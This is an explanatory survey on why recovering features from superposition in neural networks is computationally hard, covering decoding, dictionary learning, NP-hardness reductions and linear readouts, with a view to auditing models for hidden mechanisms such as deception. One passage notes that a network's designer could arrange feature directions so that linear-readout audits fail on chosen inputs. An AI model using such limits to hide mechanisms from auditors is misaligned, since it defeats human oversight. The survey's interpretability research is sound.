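# Computational hardness of recovering features from superposition

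## Superposition and the task of reading features back

An artificial neural network passes its input, such as text or an image, through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called the activation, and the length of that list is the layer's width. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, want to use an activation to identify properties of the input, such as whether the text is in French or the picture contains a dog. They call these properties features. This would be easiest if each feature corresponded to a single neuron, meaning one number in the list. Some neurons do behave this way, but many others, especially in language models, respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which features share neurons, allowing the layer to hold more features than it has neurons.

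Features in superposition share space, which makes them harder to find. An auditor checking whether a network contains a mechanism that ordinary testing has not triggered may have to recover features that nobody has labelled. That search could take anywhere from a modest to an impractical amount of computing time.

### Why overlap causes interference

The usual model is short. Number the features from 1 to n and write f_i for the value of feature i on a given input, with f_i = 0 when the feature is absent. Each feature has its own direction w_i, a vector of m numbers, where m is the width. The activation is the sum of the directions, each scaled by its feature's value:

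h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + … + f_n w_n = Wf

The dictionary is the matrix W whose columns are the feature directions. Superposition means there are more features than dimensions (n > m). A space of m dimensions can have at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so some of the n directions must overlap. The obvious way to read feature i is to take the dot product of h with w_i. If the directions have length 1, this gives f_i plus interference, which is the sum of (w_i · w_j) f_j over every other active feature j.

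*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, works through an example with three unit directions in a plane. The directions are at 120° to one another, so each pair has dot product −1/2, and feature values are zero or positive. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the dot products of h with the three directions are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU, the standard neural-network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, then recovers the feature values exactly. If the first two features are both active with value 1, the dot products are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the ReLU recovers the right features at half strength. If all three are active at equal strength, the directions cancel and h is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

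In the case with two active features, the feature values (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) produce the same activation, because adding the same amount to all three values leaves the activation unchanged. The reason to prefer the first reading is that it uses fewer features. All recovery from superposition relies on this preference for sparse explanations, meaning explanations with few active features.

How well features can be recovered depends heavily on the decoder, as an example with two features in one dimension shows. Let f_1 and f_2 each equal 1 with probability p, independently, and otherwise 0, and store them in opposite directions, so that h = f_1 − f_2. A ReLU decoder estimates f_1 as the positive part of h and f_2 as the negative part. It errs only when both features equal 1, so the mean squared error for each feature is p². Dividing this by the feature's variance, p(1 − p), gives the share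 of variance left unexplained, p/(1 − p). This share approaches zero as the features get rarer, falling from about 11% at p = 0.1 to about 0.01% at p = 0.0001.

A linear decoder does not improve, because each feature contributes the same variance to h. The squared correlation between f_1 and h is therefore exactly 1/2 for every p, and the best linear estimate leaves half the variance of f_1 unexplained. This estimate is half of h plus a constant, so it drops by 1/2 whenever f_2 fires alone, although f_1 has not changed. As Shi and colleagues point out, a poor score from a linear probe (a linear readout fitted to detect one named property) is therefore weak evidence that the feature is missing.

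Small networks, at least, find such arrangements in training. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A linear network never gains from storing more features than it has dimensions, because the added interference always increases the loss by more than storing the extra feature reduces it.

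Evidence that h = Wf describes large trained networks is mixed. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested the additive assumption on an image network by adding its activations for an elephant and a pink ball, then comparing the sum with its activation for a picture of both. Over ten such examples, the match beat their baseline. But Shi and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent some concepts in several dimensions and some quantities along curves. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) also warns that when methods assume sparse sums of parts, their results will reflect that assumption, so using those results to support the model risks circularity. Most hardness results in this field assume the model. In a real network, nobody knows the true W to compare with, and "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues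 lean towards "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron", but say they are not much attached to it.

### A running case

In the numerical example that follows, the width is plausible for a language model, but the other values are illustrative because nobody has measured them.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Width, m | 4,096 |
| Features, n | 1,000,000 (about 244 per dimension) |
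| Features active on an average input, k | 100 |
| Probability that a given feature fires, p | 0.0001 (once in 10,000 inputs) |
| Probability that a given pair fires together | once in 100 million inputs |
| Possible sets of 100 active features | about 10^442 |

A million directions cannot all be orthogonal in 4,096 dimensions, but their overlaps can be small. For unit directions, the average squared dot product between two of them is at least about 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, and random directions come close to this minimum. In 4,096 dimensions, a typical overlap is then 1/64, or about 0.016.

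One such overlap is harmless, but a hundred active features, each with value 1, together produce interference with a standard deviation of about 10/64, or 0.16, on every reading. Suppose we compute all million dot products and count a feature as present if its reading exceeds 0.5. Almost all of the 100 active features pass, but so do roughly 690 absent ones. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lets through about one absent feature and misses about five active ones. This crude method nearly works here because 100 is small compared with 4,096. With 1,000 active features, the interference would have a standard deviation of about 0.5, and a reading would be a poor indicator of whether a feature is present.

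### Why a safety claim might need the whole list

Besides describing small networks, Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive. Testing can show that a model behaved well on the inputs somebody tried. A claim about all inputs needs a statement that begins "for every feature in the network", which nobody can justify without a list of the features. A complete list would also help with what they call "unknown unknowns", the problems no one thought to test for. If each feature had its own neuron, a list of the neurons would be enough, but under superposition features share neurons.

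"Toy Models of Superposition" calls any method that makes it possible to enumerate all the features a "solution to superposition". It treats this as equivalent to unfolding activations, which means converting h back into the long sparse vector f. This is because, given the feature directions, compressed sensing (the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements) can recover f with high probability.

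In a footnote, Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that showing a network has no "deceptive behaviour" feature isn't quite the goal, because a model that represents the world will need to represent unsavoury behaviour too. The useful claim would be subtler, for instance that no such feature takes part in certain circuits. That claim still covers all the features, so this kind of argument needs the full list of features, but the list alone is not enough.

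They see three ways to get one: train networks without superposition, recover the directions from an ordinary network afterwards, or change training slightly so that later recovery is easier. The first probably reduces performance, because superposition lets a network behave like a larger one. The second doesn't change the network, so all the difficulty is in the search. They expected that search to be enormous for a large language model. It would start from a matrix of millions of neurons by billions of tokens and look for perhaps a thousand times as many directions as neurons, with no easy way of knowing how many to look for.

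### Three different tasks

"Reading features back" covers three jobs, and results about one of them often get quoted as if they were about another.

Decoding, or sparse coding, is the task of finding which few features produced a single activation h, given the dictionary W. When the feature directions are suitably random, fast nonlinear algorithms can do this at a width of order k log(n/k). *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) applies this classical result to interpretability.

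In dictionary learning, the auditor does not know W and must find the directions from N activations. Elhage and colleagues write this as a factorisation H = AB, where H is a matrix with one activation per row, A is sparse, and B contains the directions. Both A and B are unknown, and each would be much easier to find given the other. The popular fast method is to use sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rebuild activations from a few active units.

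Detection is the less demanding task of deciding whether a network contains a feature direction that is missing from a given list. Anyone who can learn the full dictionary can also do this, so detection is never harder than learning, and a proof that detection is infeasible would show that learning is infeasible too. Detection is also the task closest to an auditor's concern, since a network with 999,999 benign features could still be dangerous if one more feature triggers harmful behavior.

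Features in superposition cannot be detected by finding a direction, subtracting everything that lies along it, and looking at what remains, though this would work without superposition. Elhage and colleagues note that one cannot simply remove a direction, even after identifying it as a feature, because other features lie partly along it. In the running case, subtracting any 4,096 linearly independent directions leaves nothing, even though more than 99% of the features are still unlisted.

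But checking a proposed direction is easy, because along a feature's true direction in the running case, the reading jumps to around 1 once in 10,000 inputs, while interference alone exceeds 0.75 less than once in a million. However, the feature adds only about 0.4% to the variance along its own direction, so a search for unusually large variance will mostly find noise. It remains an open question whether some efficient procedure can find the right direction.

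### What "hard" means

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient when it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. This definition includes algorithms that are too slow to use. On a machine doing 10^15 operations a second, n² steps for the running case take a thousandth of a second and n³ steps take about 17 minutes, but n^5 steps take some 30 million years. No machine could try all 10^442 sets of active features.

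A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly. To show that a new problem is NP-hard, researchers translate instances of a known NP-hard problem into instances of the new one. Most experts believe that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms (the conjecture that P does not equal NP), but nobody has proved it. A simple example of an NP-hard problem is subset sum, in which one must find numbers in a given list of whole numbers that add up to a target. Subset sum is the special case of decoding in which m = 1 and every feature value is 0 or 1.

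NP-hardness is a worst-case claim: if P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm solves every instance, but the hard instances may be contrived. Subset sum, for example, is easy when the numbers are small. Average-case hardness is the stronger and more relevant claim that efficient algorithms fail on typical instances from a stated distribution, such as random directions with independent features. The evidence for it is usually a reduction from another problem believed to be hard on average, or a proof that some broad family of algorithms fails. Both kinds of evidence depend heavily on the distribution, and no one has specified the distribution that trained networks come from.

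Features are identifiable if the data determine them up to harmless changes such as renumbering. If every feature were active on every input with independent Gaussian values of equal variance, the activations would also be Gaussian, with a shape that depends only on the product of W with its own transpose. Many different dictionaries share that product, so no amount of computing time would be enough to identify the right one. Sparse features avoid this problem because their values are far from Gaussian, although a sum of many sparse features starts to look Gaussian, as Elhage and colleagues remark about generative models. Some dictionaries may be identifiable even though no efficient algorithm can find them. An auditor with plenty of data but limited computing time could then miss a mechanism that uses those features.

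### What the auditor gets to see

How hard the search is also depends on what the auditor has access to:

- **Sampled activations.** The auditor runs a fixed body of text or images through the network and records h each time. Dictionary learning usually assumes this much and no more. Ten million samples would show each feature of the running case about 1,000 times, but would probably never show a feature that fires once in a billion inputs.
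- **Chosen inputs.** The auditor picks inputs and watches the response, so each question can build on the last answer. Shi and colleagues treat this as a different problem from learning on samples, with its own recovery guarantees.
- **Weights.** These are the numbers that define the network's computation. Whoever holds them can run the network on anything, which includes the two kinds of access above, and can also study how one layer acts on the directions in another.
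- **The record of training.** This covers the training data, the code, the random seeds and saved copies of the network from along the way. With it the auditor can ask when a direction appeared and which examples put it there.

A proof that no fast algorithm can recover features from sampled activations does not rule out a fast algorithm that uses the weights. Companies that train networks have all four kinds of access to their own models if they keep their records, but an outside auditor may have only the first two.

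## Finding the active features when their directions are known

Even an auditor who already has the dictionary W still has to decode each activation h. Infinitely many lists of feature values f satisfy Wf = h when features outnumber dimensions, and the decoder should return the sparsest. Writing ‖f‖₀ for the number of nonzero entries, the problem is:

minimise ‖f‖₀ subject to Wf = h

If the activation contains noise, Wf only has to be within some distance of h. Decoding in this sense is NP-hard in the worst case, but it is easy for random directions at the sizes in the running case. Whether it is hard for a trained network depends on the geometry of the network's dictionary.

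### Why decoding is NP-hard

The usual proof, which goes back to Natarajan in 1995, starts from exact cover by three-element sets, a standard NP-hard problem. Given a list of triples drawn from m elements, the problem is to decide whether some of the triples together contain every element exactly once. One example has six elements and seven triples: A = {1,2,3}, B = {1,4,5}, C = {2,4,6}, D = {3,5,6}, E = {4,5,6}, F = {1,2,5} and G = {2,3,5}.

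To turn this into a decoding problem, use one neuron per element and one feature per triple. Each feature's direction has a 1 at the three elements of its triple and a 0 elsewhere:

| Neuron | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
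| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The activation to explain, h, is 1 at all six neurons. Each active feature affects only three neurons, so an explanation needs at least two features. Two are enough only if their triples do not overlap, because overlapping triples leave some neuron at zero. A two-feature explanation therefore exists exactly when two of the triples form an exact cover, as A and E do here. For m elements the minimum is m/3 features, and *A Relaxation Argument for Optimization in Neural Networks and Non-Convex Compressed Sensing* (2020) uses the same count to show that a solution reaches this minimum only if an exact cover exists. A fast decoder for all dictionaries would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. With six elements one can try all 21 pairs of triples, but the number of combinations grows rapidly with the size of the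 puzzle.

The most popular shortcut, ℓ1 minimisation, also fails on this example. It replaces the count of nonzero entries with the sum of their absolute values, which linear programming can minimise in polynomial time. But the entries of each direction in the table add up to 3 and those of h add up to 6, so the feature values in any exact explanation add up to 2, and their absolute values add up to at least 2. Setting A and E to 1 reaches this minimum, and so does setting A, B, C and D to 1/2 each, so ℓ1 minimisation does not favour the explanation with two features over the one with four.

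The problem remains hard even if a small error is allowed, because a wrong pair of triples leaves a neuron at 0 where h has a 1. In the version in *Lower bounds on the performance of polynomial-time algorithms for sparse linear regression* (2014), any sufficiently sparse approximation with an error below 1/2 reveals the cover. The problem also remains hard if feature values must be zero or positive, as they are after a ReLU. The cover in the example already has positive values, and *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems* (NGuyen, Soussen and colleagues, 2019) extends the hardness proofs to the non-negative case.

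The problem stays hard even if the decoder may use a few more features than necessary. Tillmann (2014), in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning*, builds 0/1 dictionaries of the same kind from set-cover problems in which either k sets cover every element exactly once or every cover needs about k ln m sets. An efficient decoder that always came within a factor slightly below ln m of the fewest features could distinguish these cases, which would imply P = NP. At a width of m = 4,096, ln m is about 8.3, but the theorem is about problems of growing size and does not show that any particular width is hard.

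### When small overlaps make it easy

The directions in the puzzle overlap heavily. A and F share two of their three elements, so the cosine between them is 2/3, while a typical overlap in the running case is 0.016. The number of active features, m/3, is also large relative to the width. A simple greedy algorithm provably finds the right answer when the overlaps are small enough for the number of active features.

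That algorithm is orthogonal matching pursuit. It computes the dot product of h with every direction, picks the direction with the largest reading in absolute value, and fits the values of all the directions picked so far by least squares. It then subtracts the fit from h and repeats on what is left. Let μ be the coherence of W, the largest absolute cosine between two different feature directions, and suppose that k features are active and the largest has size F. The reading for that feature is at least F − (k − 1)μF, because each of the other k − 1 active features can reduce it by at most μF. The reading for an absent feature is at most kμF. The first pick is therefore correct whenever 1 − (k − 1)μ is greater than kμ, which rearranges to:

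k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

The remainder after the subtraction is still a combination of the same k directions, so the argument applies at every step. The algorithm never picks a direction twice, because the least-squares fit removes any component along the directions already chosen. It therefore finds all the active features in k steps. The same condition guarantees that no other explanation is as sparse and that ℓ1 minimisation also succeeds.

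Coherence is easy to check, because it only involves pairs. The running case has about 5 × 10^11 pairs of directions, which a machine doing 10^15 operations a second could compare in a few seconds. Unfortunately, coherence cannot be very small when n is much larger than m. The Welch bound, a limit on how far apart unit directions can be, gives

μ ≥ √((n − m)/(m(n − 1)))

For n = 1,000,000 and m = 4,096, the right-hand side is 0.0156, so even for a perfectly arranged dictionary, the condition on k can guarantee recovery of at most 32 active features, fewer than the 100 in the running case. Random directions do worse, because among so many pairs a few overlap much more than usual. Their largest cosine is likely to be about 0.11, which guarantees recovery of only about five active features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves a bound for directions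 with random entries of ±1/√m. At these sizes, the bound implies that every overlap is below 0.126 with 99% probability.

The condition is strict because its proof assumes that every overlap is as large as the largest and that all of them shift the reading in the harmful direction. In a random dictionary, overlaps have mixed signs and mostly cancel. But Shi and colleagues point out that arguments based on coherence alone cannot guarantee recovery of more than about √m active features when n is much larger than m.

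### Restricted isometry

A better guarantee looks at whole groups of directions. The restricted isometry constant δ_s of W is the smallest number for which every vector x with at most s nonzero entries satisfies

(1 − δ_s)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Wx‖² ≤ (1 + δ_s)‖x‖²

where ‖x‖ is the ordinary length of x. If δ_s is small, W nearly preserves the length of every such vector. The relevant value of s is 2k, because two explanations with k active features differ in at most 2k entries. If they produced the same activation, W would map their difference to zero, and δ_2k would be at least 1. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, cites a theorem of Candès that if δ_2k is below √2 − 1, or about 0.414, ℓ1 minimisation recovers every f with k active features exactly and remains stable in bounded noise.

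Random directions meet this condition for many more active features than coherence allows, at least as the width grows. For a fixed group of 2k random directions, the probability of badly distorting some combination of them shrinks exponentially with m. The number of such groups grows roughly like (n/k)^(2k). The chance that any group fails is at most the product of these two quantities, which is negligible when m is at least some constant times k log(n/k). The number of active features k can therefore grow nearly in proportion to m, compared with √m under the coherence condition.

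The theorem's constants are too strict for it to cover 100 active features in the running case. It allows groups of 200 directions to stretch combinations by a factor of at most 1.414 in squared length, but even a typical group of 200 random directions in 4,096 dimensions stretches some combinations by about 1.49.

Yet decoding the running case is easy if the directions are random and independent of which features are active. The first step is the crude thresholding already described, but with the cutoff lowered to 0.45. If all active features have value 1, this keeps all 100 about 98% of the time, along with some 2,000 absent ones. The roughly 2,100 candidates are fewer than the 4,096 dimensions, so their random directions are linearly independent. Fitting their values by least squares therefore gives exactly 1 for each active feature and 0 for the rest. The procedure takes around 40 billion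 arithmetic operations, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. Noise would make the fit less exact, and the first step would usually miss a feature with a value of only 0.3. Methods that subtract the strong features first can do better on weak ones.

Coherence and restricted isometry conditions guarantee success on every combination of k active features, while the guarantee for the two-step method covers only most combinations. This difference explains much of the apparent conflict between theorems in this area.

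### Certifying a particular dictionary

An auditor has one particular dictionary, which may not have small restricted isometry constants even though most random dictionaries do. Checking this directly from the definition means examining every group of 2k directions, and the running case has about 10^825 groups of 200. There is probably no fast general method, because Bandeira and colleagues proved in 2013 that verifying restricted isometry for a given matrix, sparsity and constant is NP-hard. Ding and colleagues gave evidence in 2021 that even for random Gaussian matrices, certification takes more than polynomial time once the sparsity is well above √m.

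A single bad group of directions is enough to break the property. If one direction were the scaled sum of 100 others, activating those 100 features equally would produce the same activation as activating that one feature alone. A sparse decoder would return the single feature even when the other 100 were the true cause. The dictionary could still work well on other inputs.

Without a certificate, the auditor can often still check individual answers. Suppose that any 4,096 of the directions are linearly independent, which is true of random directions with probability 1. Two different exact explanations of the same activation must then differ in at least 4,097 entries. If a decoder finds an exact explanation with 100 active features, any other exact explanation must have at least 3,997. This argument requires an exact fit, because with noise there can be many approximate explanations. It also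 covers only the activation being checked, so a claim about every input still requires the certificate, which is hard to get.

### How much overlap is too much

Dictionaries with moderate overlap lie between the random dictionary and the covering puzzle, and a trained network's dictionary is probably in this range. Networks do not place directions at random. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and can have similar directions.

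Çivril (2018), in *Sparse Approximation is Provably Hard under Coherent Dictionaries*, studies how far the coherence condition can be relaxed. The known guarantees for greedy algorithms all require coherence of order 1/k. One keeps the error within a factor √(1 + 6k) of the best possible when coherence is at most 1/(3k). At k = 100 that limit is about 0.0033, which the Welch bound rules out for a million directions in 4,096 dimensions. Çivril proves that if coherence may be any fixed constant, however small, no efficient algorithm approximates the best k-feature fit within any factor unless P = NP. If coherence may be slightly larger than 1/k, namely k^(−1+ε) for a small positive ε, he rules out constant-factor approximation unless there is an efficient algorithm for Unique Games, a constraint puzzle that many theorists conjecture to be NP-hard.

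Together these results suggest that coherence of order 1/k is close to the best condition that uses coherence alone. But the proof again relies on a covering puzzle. Çivril builds 0/1 directions out of blocks so that two of them fill a block of the target only if they complement each other exactly. He stresses that these dictionaries are very special and that his theorems do not imply that compressed sensing is hard. The random dictionary in the running case has coherence of about 0.11, well above 1/k = 0.01, and is still easy to decode.

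Decoding can also succeed when coherence is high. Garg and colleagues construct dictionaries in which every pair of feature directions is almost parallel, yet a fixed linear readout recovers all the features. They start with nearly perpendicular directions and add the same large vector to each one. A readout that is nearly perpendicular to the added vector is barely affected by it. The difficulty of decoding depends less on how similar two directions are than on whether a sparse combination of directions can nearly cancel.

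Statisticians call this problem sparse linear regression, with W as the design matrix and each neuron as one measurement. Here, a design is ill-conditioned if some nearly sparse combination of its columns is close to zero. The standard method is the Lasso, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of f. Its error guarantee gets worse as the conditioning does, while the guarantee for exhaustive search does not.

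*Sparse Linear Regression and Lattice Problems* (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) gives evidence that some of this gap is unavoidable. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors. In bounded distance decoding, one is given a point close to the lattice and must find the nearby lattice point. Cryptographers believe this is hard when the basis is bad, and new encryption standards depend on it being hard. The paper uses a variant in which each of the lattice point's d coefficients is +1 or −1. It translates this problem into sparse decoding by splitting the d signs into k blocks and creating one feature for every possible pattern of signs in a block. That makes k · 2^(d/k) features, and k extra measurements ensure that one pattern is chosen per block. Finding the k active features then reveals all the signs.

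A worse-conditioned lattice basis produces a worse-conditioned design. Babai's rounding, the simplest lattice algorithm, tolerates less error when the basis is worse conditioned, much as the Lasso does when the design is. A decoder that improved sufficiently on the Lasso's guarantee for these designs would also improve on Babai's rounding. By starting from lattice problems that are hard on average, Gupte and colleagues obtain a distribution of sparse decoding problems that is also hard on average, assuming only that standard lattice problems are hard in the worst case. The correct answer is still identifiable in these problems, so more data or a better definition of a feature would not remove the difficulty. They believe this is the first average-case hardness result for sparse regression. But the designs are degenerate as well as ill-conditioned, and nobody has shown that training a network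 produces similar ones.

Milder correlations may also force efficient algorithms to use more measurements. *Lasso with Latents* (Kelner, Koehler and colleagues, 2024) considers designs whose columns are correlated because they share a few hidden factors. Exhaustive search needs about k log n measurements for these designs, while the paper's efficient algorithm, which rescales the columns before applying the Lasso, needs about k² log n. The paper also gives evidence that no efficient algorithm does substantially better over a broad class of such designs. This evidence rests on the conjecture that if low-degree polynomials of the data cannot solve a certain testing problem, no polynomial-time algorithm can. Buhai, Ding and Tiegel independently found evidence of the same gap between exhaustive search and efficient algorithms.

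In the running case, leaving out constants, k log n is about 1,400 and k² log n is about 138,000, and the width of 4,096 lies between them. If the hardest correlations of this kind occurred in a network with noisy activations, decoding could be possible in principle but infeasible in practice. It is unknown whether real dictionaries have such correlations. Kelner and colleagues say that the field lacks even a conjecture about which correlated designs are hard in general. Algorithms do exist for several kinds of ill-conditioned design on which the plain Lasso fails.

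### What different decoders need

So far the decoder could be any efficient algorithm. Interpretability researchers often use a much simpler decoder, a fixed linear readout that computes one dot product per feature. Linear readouts are also relevant to how the network itself uses features, since its next layer begins with a linear step.

Garg and colleagues ask how wide a layer must be for one linear readout to recover every feature to within an error ε, whenever at most k features are active and their values lie between −1 and 1. They assume the feature and readout directions are both chosen as well as possible. A width of order k² log n is enough, because random directions can then have coherence below ε/k, which limits the interference from the k active features to at most ε in any reading.

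Their lower bound is nearly as large, of order (k²/log k) log(n/k). The proof starts from the fact that no readout direction can have overlaps larger than ε/k with 2k or more other features. Among 2k such overlaps, at least k would have the same sign, and activating those features would push the reading off by more than ε. The table of overlaps between readout directions and feature directions has rank at most m, because everything passes through m dimensions. But a theorem of Alon shows that a table with entries near 1 on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If m is too small, every group of about n/(4k) features must therefore contain a pair with a large overlap. Turán's theorem, which relates the number of links in a network to the groups that contain no link, then implies that some feature has 2k large overlaps, which contradicts the first step.

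The quadratic growth is in k, the number of features active at once, while the dependence on the number of stored features is only logarithmic. The lower bound holds only when ε exceeds √5 · k^1.5/√n. In the running case this threshold is 2.24, and a readout that always returned zero would have an error of at most 1, so the bound is uninformative there. For an error of 1/2, it would apply only with more than 20 million features. Garg and colleagues consider the restriction minor because they mainly have in mind k of order log n, which would be around 14 here.

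ℓ1 minimisation gets by with a width that grows like k instead of k², but this comparison holds only when both decoders must work on every combination. Vompa shows that with random directions and a fixed set of active features, a linear readout also needs a width roughly proportional to k. With no noise, a width of (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ) keeps all the readings within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. His simulations, with up to 24 active features and 4,096 stored ones, suggest that this bound is somewhat conservative.

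| Decoder | Inputs covered | Width that is enough | Running case, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear readout | Every combination | Order k² log n | 2.2 million for error 1/2, by the random construction |
| One linear readout | A fixed set of active features, with 99% probability | (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ) | 15,300 for error 1/2 |
| ℓ1 minimisation | Every combination | Order k log(n/k) | k ln(n/k) is about 920, but the constant matters |
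| Threshold, then least squares | About 98% of inputs | No general formula given here | 4,096 |

The 2.2 million in the first row is more than the million neurons needed to give each feature its own. For random directions, recovery can fail when the active features are the 100 with the largest positive overlaps with any one absent feature. Those overlaps average about 0.06, so the absent feature gets a reading of about 6, while a feature that is present normally gets about 1. A random set of 100 active features would practically never produce such a large false reading.

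According to Garg and colleagues, adding a bias and a ReLU to each reading does not significantly change what a linear readout can do. A standard sparse autoencoder reads features this way, which may be one reason it misses some features that per-sample optimisation finds. A linear readout can therefore look reliable to an auditor on ordinary text and still fail on inputs that someone has chosen to cause interference. Anyone who knows the dictionary can pick the features that interfere most with a given reading, and a network's designer could arrange the directions so that particular combinations of features interfere.

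## Worst-case hardness of learning the feature directions

Dictionary learning takes an m-by-N matrix H, whose columns are the N sampled activations, and looks for a dictionary W and a sparse n-by-N matrix F of feature values such that WF equals or approximates H. Tillmann remarks that different optimisation problems go by this name. One requires an exact fit and minimises the number of nonzero entries in F. Another allows at most s active features per activation and minimises the total squared error, ‖H − WF‖². Both are NP-hard, even in cases where decoding with a known dictionary is easy.

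Both problems become trivial if the dictionary can have as many directions as activations, because each activation can then serve as its own direction. In the running example, a dictionary with a million directions could fit a million sampled activations perfectly without capturing anything about the network. The hardness results therefore concern dictionaries with fewer directions than activations.

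### The sparsest exact dictionary

Tillmann proves that the exact version is NP-hard even when n = m, where there is no superposition. If such a dictionary is known, decoding only requires inverting a matrix (f = W⁻¹h), so all the difficulty comes from not knowing the directions.

The proof starts from a problem called matrix sparsification. The input is an m-by-N matrix H of rank m, and the goal is to find an invertible matrix B for which BH has as few nonzero entries as possible. Any square dictionary W that fits H exactly must be invertible, because its directions have to span all m dimensions. The feature values are then F = W⁻¹H, so choosing W is the same as choosing B = W⁻¹. Earlier work had shown that matrix sparsification is NP-hard by reducing max cut to it. Max cut is the problem of splitting the vertices of a graph into two groups with as many edges as possible between them.

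Suppose there are five activations in two dimensions, three equal to (1, 1), one equal to (1, 0) and one equal to (0, 1). They have eight nonzero entries in the neuron basis. With (1, 1) and (1, 0) as the feature directions, the first four activations need one feature each and the last needs two, for a total of six nonzero coefficients, which is the minimum.

In two dimensions, one can find the answer by counting how many activations lie on each line through the origin. In m dimensions, the lines become hyperplanes, and the task is to choose m independent hyperplanes that contain as many activations as possible. Each row of BH lists the dot products of one row of B with all the activations, and an entry is zero when the activation lies in the hyperplane perpendicular to that row. It takes m − 1 activations to determine a hyperplane, and with ten million activations at width 4,096, there are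 more than 10^15,000 ways to choose them.

Finding a nearly optimal dictionary is also hard. Tillmann shows that no polynomial-time algorithm always comes within a factor of 2^((log m)^(1−ε)) of the fewest nonzero entries, for any ε > 0, unless every problem in NP can be solved in only slightly more than polynomial time. Complexity theorists widely believe that this is not the case, though that assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP. The factor eventually exceeds any power of log m. For ε = 0.1 and m = 4,096 the formula gives about 660, but this theorem, too, applies only as m grows. Any 4,096 independent directions already achieve a factor of 4,096, because they describe each activation with at most 4,096 features.

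These proofs require an exact fit. Tillmann left open the complexity of versions that tolerate noise or replace the count of nonzero entries with an ℓ1 penalty. These versions are closer to what interpretability researchers use.

### Two directions and one active feature

The least-squares version, which tolerates error, is NP-hard even with two directions and one active feature per activation, as Razaviyayn, Tseng and Luo (2015) prove in *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation*. In this case, the problem is to fit two lines through the origin to a set of points, with each point assigned to one line. If the lines are known, decoding a point means picking the nearer one. More generally, with known directions and any fixed s, trying every set of s features takes polynomial time, so the hardness does not come from sparse coding.

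The proof is a reduction from the densest cut problem. The goal in that problem is to split a graph's vertices into two groups P and Q, with p and q members, so as to maximise the number of edges between the groups divided by pq, the number of possible edges between them. A square is enough to show the construction. The arrows on its edges are arbitrary, and the reduction uses them only to assign signs.

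```
1 ---a---> 2
^          |
d          b
|          v
4 <---c--- 3
```

Putting opposite corners together gives a density of 4/4, because all four pairs between the two groups have an edge. Separating one corner from the rest gives 2/3, and separating two adjacent corners from the other two gives 2/4.

The graph becomes a dictionary learning problem with one activation per vertex and one neuron per edge. In a vertex's activation, an edge's neuron is 1 if the edge leaves the vertex, −1 if it enters the vertex and 0 otherwise. An additional neuron, the last in the table, has the same large value in every activation, for a reason explained below.

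| Neuron | Vertex 1 | Vertex 2 | Vertex 3 | Vertex 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (1 to 2) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| b (2 to 3) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| c (3 to 4) | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| d (4 to 1) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| extra | 98,304 | 98,304 | 98,304 | 98,304 |

Leave out the extra neuron for now, and suppose that an active feature must have the value 1. Each activation is then approximated by one of the two directions themselves, and the best direction for a group is the average of its members. If an edge has both ends in the same group, its 1 and −1 average to zero and it contributes 2 to the squared error. If it runs between the groups, each group contains one of the two entries. The average is then ±1/p in P and ±1/q in Q, which leaves an error of (1 − 1/p) + (1 − 1/q). Write |E| for the total number of edges and C for the number between the groups. Since p + q = N, the total error is

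2|E| − C(1/p + 1/q) = 2|E| − N · C/(pq)

The split with the smallest error is therefore the densest cut. For the square, the error is 4 when each group is a pair of opposite corners, about 5.33 when one corner is separated from the other three, and 6 when each group is a pair of adjacent corners. Razaviyayn and colleagues take this step from a proof by Aloise and colleagues that a standard clustering problem is NP-hard.

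In the actual problem, however, feature values are unconstrained, and the wrong cut has the lowest error. A single line fits vertices 1 and 2 with an error of 1 if their feature values have opposite signs. Another line fits vertices 3 and 4 with the same error, so this cut has a total error of 2, although it is the least dense of the three.

The extra neuron prevents this. Its value is M = 6N⁷, which is 98,304 for four vertices. We can rescale the two directions so that both have the value M at this neuron. A feature value of x then misses the target there by M(1 − x). Two directions that are zero at every other neuron achieve a total error of 8, so in the best solution no feature value can differ from 1 by more than about 0.00003.

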